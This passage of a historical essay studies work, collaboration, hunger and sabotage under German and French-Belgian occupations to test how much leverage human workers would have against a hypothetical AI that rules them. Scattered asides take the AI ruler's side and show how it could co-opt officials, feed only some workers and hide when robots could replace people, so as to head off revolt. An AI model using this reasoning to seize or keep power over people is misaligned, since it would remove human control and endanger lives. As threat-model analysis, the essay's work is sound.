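Klemann blames France's poor deliveries on a shortage of coal and raw materials, which German leaders preferred to keep for German factories, and not on sabotage. Liberman also attributes the decline in Western Europe to a lack of raw materials rather than to active or passive resistance. According to the 2019 article, when Germany tried to have French and Dutch companies supply its army in 1941 and 1942, the companies delivered until they had used up their stocks of materials and spare parts. Then transport failed, and subcontractors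 did not send the half-finished components they needed.

That sequence fits a shortage better than a loss of willingness to work, but the timing leaves some doubt. The German army suffered its first great defeat outside Moscow in December 1941, so people gained hope of a German defeat at about the same time as factories ran out of steel. Lack of coal and unwilling workers are also not fully separate explanations, because miners had to dig the coal. If French and Belgian miners worked less hard because they hated the Germans, a truck factory would have run short of coal, and a historian could easily put that down to bad supply. Much of the French shortage had other causes, though, since France had imported a large part of its coal before the war and lost its British supplies in 1940.

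German policy made the decline worse. Klemann (2008), in *War and exploitation*, distinguishes taking a share of what a conquered country produces from carrying off its workers, materials and machines. The second was easier but ruined production. This is almost exactly the choice between taxing and seizing in Thompson's model of an AI ruler. Klemann argues that Speer could revive German production only by taking labor and raw materials from the western countries, whose own output then fell. Party rivals undermined Speer's attempt to organize the system and won Hitler's support for rounding up workers and sending them to Germany. For each person the Germans took, two went into hiding, so the local economies lost far more than Germany gained.

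Thompson's AI would have recognized this as a bad bargain. Germany was losing a war, and its agencies competed with one another for whatever they could get quickly. An AI might calculate better but be just as hurried if it feared a rival.

### Hungry or unwilling

Coal pits counted their tonnes and shifts, so their records can be used to measure output per worker, which should be a better test of willingness than total output. Output per miner fell in Belgium and France during the occupation, but this may not mean that miners were less willing to work, because mines also lost experienced men and ran short of timber and equipment, and miners were hungry.

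In France, the official adult ration dropped from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to a low of 1,200, according to White. People who could afford black-market food made up part of the difference, but nutrition still worsened and more people died. Governments usually allowed miners extra food because their work was heavy, but even a fairly generous ration could leave them short of food.

Suppose a miner needs 1,700 calories a day to stay alive and another 1,800 to dig for a full shift. If his food falls from 3,500 calories to 2,600, he has 900 left for digging, enough for half a shift, however willing he is. A well-fed miner who deliberately worked at half speed would produce the same amount of coal. The hungry miner can live off body fat for a while, so his output may not fall until months after his rations do.

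Giving the miners more food would not show whether they had been too weak to work or had been holding back. Output might rise because they were stronger, or because they now thought the Germans had offered a fair deal. The first would not be evidence about loyalty, while the second would support the view that workers can bargain. A better test would compare pits with the same rations and equipment but different relations with the occupier. Even this test might not fully separate hunger from choice, since a hungry miner might choose to save his strength for growing his own potatoes rather than use it for the occupier.

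Selling on the black market was common. A farmer who sold butter privately instead of delivering it to the authorities was still working, often hard, but not for Germany. Most such sellers wanted a better price or more food for their families, and few needed a political motive. For the occupier, the effect was much like a strike, though nobody had to organize it. Klemann thinks clandestine production explains part of the apparent miracle of postwar recovery, when goods that people had been making all along reappeared in the statistics. An AI that watched every sale and every journey would make it much harder to withhold goods this way.

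### Did Ford's French company hold back?

Ford SAF, the French branch of the American car maker, built trucks and engine parts for the French army until the defeat of 1940, then supplied the German armed forces until France's liberation in 1944. After the war, the company claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have. *The politics of industrial collaboration during World War II* (Imlay and Horn, 2014) examines that claim in detail and shows how difficult it is to establish that low output was deliberate.

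The company had good reason to claim that it had deliberately delayed German orders, whether or not it had. In the autumn of 1944, French authorities were arresting industrialists who had worked for the Germans. Louis Renault died under arrest that October, and the state took over his company. But a manager who really had delayed orders would have avoided writing it down at the time, because the Germans might have found the paper. So neither the lack of wartime documents nor the postwar testimony settles whether the claim is true.

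Output was also low because steel, coal and parts were scarce throughout France, and because British bombers attacked Ford's main plant at Poissy, near Paris, in the spring of 1942. The following figures are invented, but they show what evidence could distinguish these causes from a slowdown.

Suppose a plant has enough workers to build 900 trucks a month but receives steel for only 600, and it delivers 600. The managers might tell the foremen to spread the work over the whole month. They could later say honestly that their people had worked well below capacity, but the Germans would still have received every truck the steel allowed. Now suppose the plant delivers 450 while steel for 600 keeps arriving. Unless bombing, missing parts or a lack of power explains the difference, the managers or workers are holding back, and the spare steel should be piling up in the yard or being smuggled out.

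Falling production alone would therefore prove very little. A historian would also want to know whether materials went unused, and how Ford's output compared with that of other French truck makers with similar supplies. The example also shows that a slowdown harms a ruler only when labor limits output. If a robot factory were waiting for motors, its workers could take all day over a job without harming the AI.

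Horn and Imlay describe how the company thrived despite conflicting demands from French, German and American authorities. It could still have held back production, especially if it could charge high prices, but its success makes it hard to see resistance as its main purpose.

*American Business and France, 1940-1941* notes that some American companies closed their French operations after France's defeat, while the United States was still neutral, and others carried on. A foreign owner could close a branch and live on profits from elsewhere, but its employees then had to find other jobs, and in 1941 that might well have meant working for the Germans.

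### Belgium: steel but no guns

In 1940, an informal committee of Belgian bankers and industrialists decided that Belgian companies should go back to work and supply Germany within certain limits. Its leader, Alexandre Galopin, ran the Société Générale, the holding company that dominated Belgian industry, and also chaired the board of the arms maker FN. The committee had no legal power to enforce the policy, which became known as the *Galopin doctrine*, but its members' positions gave it influence.

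They had two main reasons. Belgium could not grow enough food for its population, and they hoped that Germany would send food in exchange for industrial goods. They also remembered the First World War, when the Germans had deported large numbers of Belgian workers after much of the country's industry had shut down. If the factories were running, Germany would have less reason to deport workers again.

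The committee ruled out only weapons production. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians, companies refused to make arms and ammunition in the strict sense, and the Germans put FN under their own commissioner. Companies accepted other orders, but they systematically delayed those with a partly military use and tried to do as much work as possible for the Belgian market.

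Galopin knew that the line made limited military sense, and he openly admitted that crude steel could be as important to an enemy as finished weapons. But he had to set a limit somewhere, and he said that making weapons and ammunition would offend the workers' sense of honor.

Many power-station crews would probably like such a rule. They could refuse to assemble armed drones but keep generating electricity, which would preserve their self-respect without putting the hospital at risk. This might suit the AI, because it would need the electricity more than the drones. It could also find someone else to run the drone factory, as the Germans found others to run FN. Refusing some kinds of work on moral grounds reduces what a ruler gets only if the ruler needs that work and cannot get it done another way.

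Belgian companies had resumed work to prevent deportations, but in October 1942 Germany began to conscript Belgians for work in Germany anyway. The companies kept working, now to protect their own staff, because a job in a factory with German orders could help a worker stay in Belgium. Few employers could have stopped at that point without exposing their workers to deportation.

Belgium avoided some of what happened elsewhere. Jansoone points out in *Het dagelijks leven in Oostende tijdens de bezetting (1940-1944)* that most occupied countries had a German civilian administration, while Belgium, joined with northern France, had a military one. Dutch experience suggests that civilian rule was often harsher. Critics of the Belgian industrialists have argued that if the industrialists' policy helped keep Nazi party officials out, it did so because industry collaborated efficiently, not because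 it resisted. This seems right. The industrialists had something to offer because they could deliver steel, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that workers could bargain with an AI.

Galopin did not live to defend himself. In February 1944, gunmen from a pro-Nazi Flemish movement killed him at his home in Brussels.

### Orders from familiar officials

Germany could not spare enough people to run Western Europe itself. White writes that Pétain's willingness to collaborate kept the French population passive, so Germany needed few troops to control it. The Germans also kept French fascists out of power for much of the occupation, because fascists would have alienated people who were otherwise willing to comply. For the same reason, an AI's most enthusiastic human supporters could be the worst people to put in charge of a ministry, and a respected former minister might get far more work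 out of power station staff.

Most orders reached French people as French law. The Vichy government set economic policy for nearly the whole country, although the Germans had to approve its laws before they took effect in the occupied zone. Someone who broke a rationing or price rule was usually defying a French official and could expect the French police to enforce it.

Officials had several motives for staying. Pétain and his chief ministers expected Britain to surrender and wanted a good place for France in a German Europe. Many people thought that collaboration was the lesser evil, because Germany would otherwise take what it wanted by force. Lemmes stresses that Vichy also entered political and economic collaboration voluntarily and used the occupation to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime. An AI could get officials like these to work for it by letting them carry out plans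 that they had been unable to carry out before, without having to persuade them that its rule was good.

Officials who help a ruler may still work against it in other ways. Simon Kitson's history of French counterintelligence, discussed in Reviews in History, shows that Vichy's services arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen, even as the Vichy government supplied the German war economy. Vichy presumably saw these policies as compatible, since a government that wants to be treated as sovereign must control who spies on its territory. An AI that ruled through human ministries would have to expect similar behavior, and might tolerate much of it as long as the ministries kept the electricity running.

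Germany's demands grew, and French officials met many of them. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation. Most of these policemen had joined the force to do ordinary police work, and their own superiors gave the orders. The Dutch guidelines of 1937 left civil servants to judge whether to stay in their posts. That judgment is much harder when the harm of staying increases in stages and each new order comes from a familiar office.

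By the end of November 1942, Vichy had lost the North African colonies and the navy that had given it the leverage to win mild terms in 1940. French sailors had sunk their own fleet to keep it out of German hands. The next year, payments to Germany rose from 37 to 55 percent of recorded GDP. The loss of leverage cannot explain the whole increase, because Germany also needed more money after its defeat at Stalingrad. But the French administration was no less useful to Germany than before, while Vichy could no longer threaten to take anything important to the Allies.

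In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped functioning, and the Germans declared martial law. The senior civil servants then kept the ministries running without ministers. The government's refusal mattered politically, but workers such as power station crews still had a department to report to.

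### Who collaborated in France

In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) traced the decisions of French political leaders and asked what choices had been open to them. Vichy had chances to change sides but continued to collaborate.

Kocher and colleagues conclude that nationalism cannot explain why some people collaborated and others resisted, because both groups included nationalists. Many on the French right expected Germany to win and saw the occupation as an opportunity to defeat the left, which they considered the greater danger to France. The study does not estimate statistically how much this mattered, and one country cannot show how often factions side with an occupier against domestic rivals. But France is a modern example of what Shulman expects from human factions facing an AI.

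*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) measures one influence on collaboration. Pétain had become a national hero by commanding the French defense of Verdun in 1916. The army rotated its regiments through the battle, and whether a regiment served there under Pétain was largely a matter of chance. About 53 percent of the regular infantry regiments did. Because regiments recruited from particular areas, the researchers could compare the home towns of soldiers who had served under him with those of soldiers who had not. The two groups of towns had been similar before the First World War.

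The study then used declassified intelligence files on 95,314 Nazi collaborators. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain produced 7 percent more active collaborators per head than other towns. The effect was about the same for joining a fascist party, enlisting with German forces, hunting Jews and resisters in a paramilitary unit, and collaborating economically. The same towns had already moved toward right-wing parties between the wars. They had gained a personal connection to a hero by chance, and somewhat more of their people followed him when he later chose to work with Germany.

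The method is persuasive because nobody chose to serve under Pétain with the events of 1940 in mind. The effect is small in absolute terms. France had a little over 41 million people, so the files cover about 23 in every 10,000, and a 7 percent increase would raise that to about 25. An AI that won over a popular general or president might gain a few more active helpers. It would still rely mainly on people like the fitter who repaired a turbine in Lyon in 1942 because it was her job, whom intelligence officers had no reason to list.

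## Work under occupiers who meant to kill or starve the workers

The turbine fitter in Lyon could expect to survive the occupation if she did her job. People farther east had much less reason to expect this. *Zwangsarbeit*, Tanja Penter's study of the Donbas coalfield under German rule, describes a policy that German officials settled in the spring of 1941, before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The army would feed itself from the conquered land and send as much food as possible to Germany, and the officials accepted that several million people would starve. By the end of that year, the Germans were also murdering Jews by the hundreds of thousands.

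The occupiers still wanted coal, transport, uniforms and rockets from the people they meant to starve or kill. Most people in the occupied east worked, although refusal should have been most common there if knowing that a ruler is hostile were enough to make people refuse.

### Poland: terror for the obedient too

In *Polish Society Under German Occupation* (1979), the sociologist Jan Gross studied the General Government, the part of Poland that Germany ruled directly without annexing it. He argued that the Germans terrorized so many obedient people there that obeying did not keep people safe. German police shot hostages for things other people had done, and they closed off streets and seized whoever was there. Truth About Camps' *Poles under German Occupation* describes such round-ups as a constant feature of everyday life.

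In the earlier example, operators who went to work were safe, so refusing added 8 points to a power-station operator's expected loss (an 80 percent chance of losing 10). If random round-ups do the same harm to half of those who obey, refusing raises her risk by only 30 percentage points and her expected loss by 3 points. If the round-ups harm 70 percent of those who obey, refusing adds 1 point to her expected loss, exactly what she expected to gain by refusing.

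Gross also thought that force could not destroy a society without killing its people. The Germans left Poles almost no institutions to meet even their basic social needs, so Poles built their own. The most important was the underground state, which also took on welfare and finance.

Yet Poles kept going to work in very large numbers. At the end of 1943, the railway of the General Government, which supplied the German armies in the Soviet Union, had roughly 9,000 German employees and well over 100,000 Polish ones. Their wages were too low to feed them. In 1941 the official ration for a Pole in Warsaw was less than 700 calories a day, and people lived largely off the black market.

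A job was still worth having for the papers that came with it. *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer 2010) reports that under German occupation, the labor office could cut or stop a family's food stamps if a man failed to register. The police also raided cafés, cinemas and residential streets, and sent people who could not prove they had a job to Germany. A work card reduced the risk of being taken in these raids, though it did not protect its holder from every danger.

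Gross's argument therefore explains why people joined the underground better than it explains who turned up for work. A railwayman could drive a German supply train during the day and carry illegal newspapers home in the evening, and his railway pass made carrying them easier. If an AI punished people at random, its power stations might likewise be fully staffed by people who were plotting against it.

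### The Donbas mines

The Donbas coalfield, in what is now eastern Ukraine, produced 85 million tonnes a year before the war, more than half of the Soviet total. The Germans held its western part for 22 months, from October 1941 to September 1943, and its eastern part for only a few months. They mined 4.07 million tonnes there, about as much as the whole coalfield had produced in 18 days before the war. They had to bring more than four times that amount into the occupied Soviet lands from elsewhere, mostly for the railways.

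Penter disagrees with Soviet historians, and with older studies that followed them, that popular resistance caused this failure. The retreating Red Army had wrecked the mines so thoroughly that none could operate when the Germans arrived, and had destroyed the power stations that supplied them. Some miners had demonstrated against the demolition of their workplaces, and the Soviet security police shot or deported protesters.

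Her best evidence comes from the eastern Donbas, which the Soviets held until the summer of 1942. They had wrecked many of the mines there too, in October 1941, but patched them up when the Germans did not come. In April 1942, 75,000 people working for their own government produced about a quarter as much coal per worker as before the war. Workers under the Germans produced half that, roughly an eighth of the prewar figure. By the spring of 1943, they were producing more per worker than the Soviet-run mines had in April 1942.

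If the damage was similar in both areas, demolition and wartime shortages account for the fall from 100 percent to 25. German rule could account only for the further fall from 25 to about 12, and hunger explains at least part of that. The comparison is rough, because the Germans had another year to make repairs and brought in machinery and about 1,800 specialists, mostly from the Ruhr. But it suggests that the miners' resistance accounted for little of the lost output.

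The figures for July 1943, when the Germans held only the western part, point the same way:

| | Before the war | July 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per day | 221,300 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| Workers | 314,000 | about 55,000 |
| Coal per worker per shift | about 0.9 tonnes | about 0.3 tonnes |
| Share of workers underground | about two-thirds | about a third |
| Coal per underground worker per shift | about 1.35 tonnes | about 0.9 tonnes |

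The last row divides output per worker by the share who worked underground, since many of the others were repairing the mines. Measured this way, output was still about two-thirds of the prewar level. Fewer than half the workers were trained miners, and many had no work clothes or shoes. If those disadvantages explain most of the missing third, the workers' reluctance cannot have reduced output much by then.

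A shortage of specialists hindered the Germans less than one might expect. Most specialists seem to have stayed, though nobody knows exactly how many the Soviets evacuated. The German coal company employed 2,165 Soviet mining engineers and technicians, compared with about 3,800 in the whole coalfield before the war. They supplied plans of the mines, without which the Germans could not have reopened many of them, and advised on which to repair first. Some gave the police the names of former miners to round up.

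Penter suggests several reasons why the engineers worked for the Germans. They had to eat, and some could get rich, because senior staff could lease small pits and keep half the profit. Others had suffered under Stalin's persecution of engineers or believed the Germans would modernize the industry. A few were secretly working for the Soviet security police or for partisans.

### Bread and attendance

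Hunger did more damage. In the first months, a working miner received 325 grams of bread a day and nothing for his family. In April 1942, German inspectors reported that many of the 24,000 miners were almost too weak to work and came only under compulsion. Pay hardly helped, because in July 1943 an average month's wage bought less than five kilograms of bread on the black market.

Families survived by trading with farmers, sometimes walking several hundred kilometers to reach them. On some days a quarter of the miners were absent, and managers usually tolerated this. They gave the absent miners' rations as a bonus to those who had come to work. An attendance record would not show whether a missing miner was on strike or looking for potatoes.

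In July 1942 Hitler ordered better food for the miners, and more of it began to reach them. By November the workforce had grown to more than 100,000, partly because the Germans had captured more mines and brought in prisoners of war, but many miners also came back voluntarily once there was food. The company later introduced piecework, food bonuses and garden plots. In July 1943 it matched its best output of the previous winter with little more than half as many people. Finished repairs must account for some of the improvement, but a German report of November 1942 noted that experienced miners worked noticeably better when they had their old jobs back and a manager who treated them properly.

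The Germans treated prisoners of war far worse and got much less from them. By the end of September 1942 they had put 39,000 in camps at the mines, but only a little over half could work, because the rest were unfit or lacked clothes or guards. In November more than 12 percent died. At that rate, almost four out of five would be dead within a year. The prisoners worked only while a German was watching. The company reported this as passive resistance, though exhausted men would also have stopped when they could. Most were farmers who had never worked in a mine. By March 1943 hardly any were left in the mines.

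Valentin Nikitenko, a survivor who was a teenager at the time, told Penter that the Germans left people alone if they worked, while the SS threw people without a work card down a mine shaft. He was describing what people believed as much as a rule the SS followed, but the shaft did exist and held one of the largest mass graves in the region.

The records of the individual mines have disappeared, so small groups could have worked slowly on purpose without leaving a trace. Soviet rule had also accustomed people to compulsion. A 1940 law made it a crime to quit a job without permission or to arrive late. In 1946, under Soviet rule again, a miner named Zhuravlev said publicly that he did not care whether he cut coal for the Germans or the Soviets. Workers who had never known forced labor might react more strongly to it.

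### Foreign workers in Germany

Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimate that about 13.5 million foreigners worked in Germany during the war, and that 80 to 90 percent of them were forced laborers (Spoerer 2002, *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*). ENRS, a European remembrance network, gives numbers by group, which add up to more than 13.5 million because some people moved between groups.

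| Group | Number | What is known about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign civilians | 8.4 million | About 10 percent of workers from the Soviet Union died, more than in any other civilian group |
| Prisoners of war | 4.6 million | Very high among Soviet prisoners, much lower among western ones |
| Camp prisoners and Jews in forced labor | 1.7 million | Extremely high, especially in construction |

About 2.5 million of these people died, most of them concentration camp prisoners or Soviet prisoners of war. The Soviet civilians, whom the Germans called Eastern workers, died at six times the rate of German workers of the same age. That 10 percent excludes those the Germans sent on to concentration camps.

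Spoerer ranks these workers by whether they could leave, could complain with any effect, and had a normal chance of surviving. Forced laborers in the narrow sense could not leave but could still complain. Slave laborers could do neither. He calls concentration camp prisoners, Soviet prisoners of war and Polish Jewish prisoners of war "less-than-slaves", because a slave owner normally has an interest in keeping slaves alive, and the SS, which owned the camps, often had no such interest.

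German industry came to depend on foreign workers. They made up a fifth of the labor force in August 1944, according to the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe*. Spoerer doubts that any sizable manufacturer was managing without them by the end of the war. Escape was difficult even from an unguarded camp, because a worker's home was either under German occupation or across the front. Many who ran away were only looking for a better job elsewhere in Germany.

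### How much they produced

Firms often compared foreign workers' output with that of Germans doing the same job, but the results depended heavily on the task and on the workers' training and food. Managers also had reasons to skew the figures, because low output supported a request for more workers and high output made the manager look competent.

The fees that firms paid for camp prisoners also give some evidence of how much the prisoners produced. From October 1942 the state charged 4 marks a day for an unskilled prisoner and 6 for a skilled one, between 45 and 65 percent of a German worker's pay. Many firms competed for prisoners at that price, so they presumably expected the work to be worth the fee. But a firm with no other source of labor might have paid more than the prisoners' output was worth.

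Tobias Jopp (2021) measured prisoners' output more carefully for the First World War, using data on every coal mine in the Ruhr and statistical methods designed to isolate the effect of employing prisoners of war. He found that an average prisoner produced 32 percent as much as a regular miner. Germany was not trying to exterminate those prisoners, so output can be very low without starvation or mass killing. Inexperience and unwillingness probably both contributed, but the average doesn't show how much each mattered.

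Spoerer writes that, as the war went badly, German officials recognized that better food and higher wages raised output disproportionately. Food had this effect because workers could put into work only the calories they didn't need to stay alive. A hypothetical miner who needs 1,700 calories a day to stay alive has 500 left for work if he eats 2,200. If his food increases by 10 percent, to 2,420 calories, he has 720 left, an increase of 44 percent.

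The chemical company IG Farben tried other incentives first. At Monowitz, its construction site beside Auschwitz, prisoners did as little as they could to save their strength, and driving all of them harder would have taken many more guards. In 1943 the company began rewarding good workers with vouchers for stationery, tooth powder and visits to a brothel, but not for food. Output did not rise as the company had hoped. Late in 1944, chemical firms in the region concluded that food, not money, determined how much prisoners produced, and decided to feed people according to their performance.

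That did not mean feeding everyone better. Two prisoners on 2,000 calories each have 300 left for work, or 600 between them. If an employer instead gives one 2,700 calories and the other 1,300, the first has 1,000 for work and the second starves, but the employer gets more work from the same food. The Red Army reached Auschwitz before the firms could do much with their plan. Still, the arithmetic weakens the hope that a ruler who wants work will keep its workers alive. It may feed only some of them, particularly if it can easily replace the rest.

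Prisoners were easiest to replace on building sites. Around 35,000 prisoners worked for IG Farben at Monowitz, and between 23,000 and 30,000 of them died. Firms had to spend weeks training prisoners for factory work, and those prisoners died at markedly lower rates, partly because they worked indoors. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better a prisoner's chance of surviving it. Skilled prisoners benefited from being useful even though they had no power to bargain, much as Thompson's model of a ruler choosing between taxing and robbing would predict, but most gained only time.

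### Rockets at Mittelbau-Dora

Forced laborers did complicated work despite fear and hatred in the tunnels of Mittelbau-Dora, in central Germany. From August 1943, the SS brought tens of thousands of camp prisoners and other forced laborers there, first to build an underground factory and then to make V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets in it. They worked 12-hour shifts, and at first they went months without going outside. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camp and its branches, and about a third died.

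From the autumn of 1944 the factory nevertheless produced roughly 600 V-2 rockets a month. Thousands of German civilians worked alongside the prisoners, supervising assembly and testing parts. Most of the deaths occurred during the tunneling, on other construction sites and in the chaos of the last months. Prisoners who assembled rockets had a better chance of surviving. Dora therefore treated its builders as more expendable than its assemblers, and an AI could divide its workers in the same way.

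The prisoners at Dora had a stronger reason for sabotage than most forced laborers. Spoerer writes that many believed the German propaganda about a miracle weapon and thought they were building something that could prolong their own captivity and kill their families at home. Concern for their families, which would give power station workers a reason to keep the machines running, gave these prisoners a reason to sabotage the weapons. Prisoners of several nationalities formed a resistance organization and sabotaged production, and many of the weapons failed to reach their targets.

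No one knows how many V-2s failed because of sabotage. The V-2 was a new and unreliable design, and rockets that German engineers had built at their own test center also exploded or broke up in the air. A bad weld could be the work of a saboteur, an exhausted man or someone who had never welded before. The SS hanged suspected saboteurs in front of the other prisoners, which is evidence that it feared sabotage but weaker evidence that the prisoners committed it.

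Sabotage seems to have been rare among foreign workers in Germany as a whole. A former head of the office that policed them estimated after the war that they had committed about 6,800 acts a year, roughly one for every 1,100 workers. Even the security police thought that nearly all of these acts had personal motives. The estimate includes only what the police noticed, so it leaves out any sabotage skillful enough to escape detection.

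### Survival through work in Łódź

In the ghettos of occupied Poland, some Jewish leaders hoped to save people by making them useful to the Germans. The largest attempt was in Łódź, an industrial city that Germany had annexed. In the spring of 1940 the Germans sealed about 160,000 Jews into a district there. They had put Chaim Rumkowski in charge of the ghetto's internal affairs. Under the slogan "Our only way is work", he organized workshops that made uniforms and other goods, mainly for the German army.

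When he began, Germany had not yet decided to kill all the Jews of Europe. The immediate danger was hunger. The Germans had taken most of what people in the ghetto owned, and these people had almost nothing left to exchange for food except their work. Hans Biebow, the German manager of the ghetto, made money from the workshops, so he also wanted them to continue.

In January 1942 the Germans began taking people from the Łódź ghetto to Chełmno, where they killed them in gas vans. They claimed to be resettling them. By mid-May they had taken about 55,000 people, mostly those without jobs. That spring, bundles of deportees' clothing began to arrive in the ghetto, and Jews whom the Germans brought in from nearby towns described losing their children. Some people now understood that deportation meant death, but others could not believe it or had no way to be sure.

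In September the Germans demanded the children under ten, the sick and people over 65. Rumkowski asked parents in a public speech to give up their children, because he believed that everyone would die otherwise. The Germans took more than 15,000 people. After that, few could have had much hope for those who had been taken. But work also appeared to keep people alive, since the Germans had mostly spared the workers.

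The Germans carried out no more mass deportations from the ghetto for more than a year and a half. Nearly 90,000 people remained, and almost everyone who could work did so, including older children. Hunger and disease continued to kill them, but the ghetto survived while the Germans destroyed almost every other ghetto in Poland. The Białystok and Vilna ghettos, whose leaders had also relied on work to keep people alive, had been destroyed by the end of September 1943.

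The people in the Łódź ghetto had few alternatives to working. They had almost no weapons, and the Germans had sealed the ghetto unusually tightly. Many Germans lived in the surrounding city, and the Polish underground was weak there. Working made sense if it gave them a better chance than revolt or escape of surviving until Germany lost the war. By the summer of 1944 that chance was no longer small. The Red Army had reached the Vistula, less than 150 kilometers away, and more than 70,000 people were still alive in the ghetto.

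The Red Army stopped there until January. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had already ordered the destruction of the ghetto, although Albert Speer's armaments ministry wanted to keep its production. In June and July the Germans killed about 7,000 people at Chełmno. In August they sent more than 60,000 to Auschwitz, after Biebow assured them they would work in Germany. The SS selected some for labor and murdered most of the others on arrival, including Rumkowski. Probably no more than about 10,000 people from the ghetto survived the war.

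The ghetto made goods that customers wanted, and its German manager had a stake in its survival. This did not save it, because Himmler wanted the Jews dead regardless of what they produced. A ruler who values the killing itself may go ahead even when he loses by every economic measure. Thompson's AI, by contrast, gives no weight to human welfare, so it would kill workers only if it gained something else by doing so.

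Employers could still save small groups of workers by arguing that they were useful. Spoerer cites the businessmen Berthold Beitz and Oskar Schindler, who persuaded the SS that their Jewish workers would be hard to replace. Both men wanted to save those workers, but most workers had no such employer.

### Workers who knew they would die

John Clark Levin expects people to resist desperately once they can see that an AI's rule will kill them. The closest test of this is the prisoners whom the SS kept alive in the extermination camps to sort the belongings of the dead and burn the bodies. They knew what the camp was for and expected to die there. Most kept working for months, because the SS immediately killed anyone who refused, and working kept them alive a little longer.

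Some prisoners forced to work in the death camps did rebel. At Treblinka they rose in August 1943, when they had burned most of the bodies and expected the SS to kill them next. At Sobibor, prisoners learned from notes hidden in dead men's clothes that the SS had murdered the last workers from another camp, Bełżec, when their work was finished. In October 1943 they killed several guards. About 300 prisoners escaped, and around 50 of those survived the war. A year later, prisoners at the Auschwitz crematoria rebelled when the SS was about to kill many of them.

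In all three camps, people rebelled when they believed that the SS would soon stop needing them. This supports Levin only in part, because they had long known that the SS meant to kill them. Knowing that the danger was now close seems to have mattered more. They also needed time to organize, which their work had given them. Fear of a revolt would give an AI one more reason to hide the date when its robots could take over the work.

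Resistance could also get other workers killed. Less than three weeks after the revolt at Sobibor, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in camps around Lublin. Many had been making uniforms and other supplies for the German army. Himmler gave up their labor because he feared more uprisings.

Outside the camps, people under the same rulers had more to lose by rebelling and more ways to avoid working. A Donbas miner could improve his chances of surviving by going to work, or leave for a village where there was food. In 1943, when German officials called up whole age groups for work in Germany, a large share of those called up ran away, and some injured or poisoned themselves to fail the medical examination. By then, most people in the Donbas hated the idea of deportation far more than work in the local mines. They had heard what happened to people who went to Germany, and a job at the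 mine could keep them at home.

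## What strikes, slowdowns and sabotage achieved

Some workers under occupation did stop working, openly and in large numbers. The two longest refusals lasted about eight months each, and in both cases the strikers' pay came from sources the occupier did not control. One disrupted Germany's main coal and steel district in 1923, and the other stopped the Dutch railways in the last winter of the Second World War.

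### The Ruhr, 1923

After the First World War, Germany owed France and Belgium reparations, partly in coal. When it fell behind, five French divisions and one Belgian division marched into the Ruhr on 11 January 1923, according to TheCollector's *French & Belgian Occupation of the Ruhr*. A commission of engineers came with them to keep the coal moving. German History in Documents and Images notes that the occupation had the opposite effect, because the German government responded with a policy of obstruction and passive resistance.

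The historian Conan Fischer writes in *Ruhr Occupation* (1914-1918-online, 2016) that the refusal began in the region's labor movement and spread to officials and businesses. Railwaymen would not run trains for the occupiers, and miners stopped work when troops came for coal. The German government covered the costs of idle mines and factories, so miners could refuse without losing their wages.

France and Belgium imposed military law, expelled German officials with their families and sealed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany. The blockade wrecked the local economy and disrupted food supplies. About 300,000 starving children left for farms in unoccupied Germany. By one estimate, 137 civilians died because of the occupation.

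In May, the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, presented accounts to show that the occupation was paying for itself. Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923) gives his figures up to the first of that month:

| Item | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Cost of the occupation | 63.65 |
| Customs, export licenses, forests and fines | 36.00 |
| Seized coal and coke | 36.68 |
| Surplus | 9.03 |

Poincaré was defending his own policy, and he left out a large cost. Germany had been delivering most of the coal it owed before the troops arrived, so the seized coal partly replaced coal France would have received anyway. About half the income came from charges and fines that French officials could collect without the miners' help.

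That spring, the Marxist economist Eugen Varga (1923) thought passive resistance had succeeded and left France in a hopeless position. But Germany was losing the region's taxes while it paid for the idle mines, and it covered the gap by printing money. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks in January and averaged nearly 100 million in September. In August, workers across Germany went on strike against their own government, which resigned. The new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance on 26 September.

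Fischer finds that France gained little from its apparent victory. As its own finances worsened, France turned to Britain and the United States for help. Both wanted it out of the Ruhr, and its last troops left in August 1925. The strikers denied France much of what it came for, but the German government, which was paying them, ran out of sound money before France gave up. Anyone supporting a striking power-station crew from abroad would need enough money to pay them for longer than the AI could manage without them.

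### The Dutch railways, 1944–1945

The Dutch railway company, NS, served the occupier for four years before its employees went on strike. According to Spoorwegmuseum's *Loyal cooperation*, NS agreed to run every transport the German army required in return for keeping its Dutch management. The board thought a German takeover would endanger passengers and supplies of coal and food. NS kept to the agreement. Its trains also carried more than 100,000 Jews on their way to the camps, and no railway strike stopped those transports.

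On 17 September 1944, Allied airborne troops landed near Arnhem, and the Dutch government in London called a railway strike by radio to keep German reinforcements away. Spoorwegmuseum's *The railway strike* describes a hasty decision in which only the prime minister and the war minister took part. The deputy president of the railway company, NS, heard about it afterwards. A coded message, "Versteeg's children should now go to bed", confirmed to the managers that the order was genuine.

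More than 30,000 employees stopped work. They expected liberation within weeks, and both their government and their managers wanted them to strike. Going to work had also become dangerous. According to the Spoorwegmuseum's *Danger!*, Allied pilots could not tell German army trains from civilian ones, and their attacks killed 276 people in 1944, including dozens of NS employees.

Local managers could still keep workers from striking. Most railway staff in the province of Friesland joined the strike, but the station master at Harlingen refused, and two-thirds of his staff kept working. Hendrik Wietsma, a shunter there who did strike, went into hiding because he feared the station master would give the Germans his name.

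NS had set aside only one month's pay for an emergency. The National Support Fund, a resistance organization, found most of the rest of the strikers' pay. It exchanged forged securities for genuine treasury bonds worth 51 million guilders, deceiving the central bank, whose president was a Dutch Nazi. Hundreds of couriers, mostly women on bicycles, delivered wages and food coupons to the strikers' families. One employee's monthly advance had been 140 guilders. At that rate, paying 30,000 people for seven and a half months would cost 31.5 million guilders, so the fraud could have covered the whole strike, although the fund also supported many other people in hiding.

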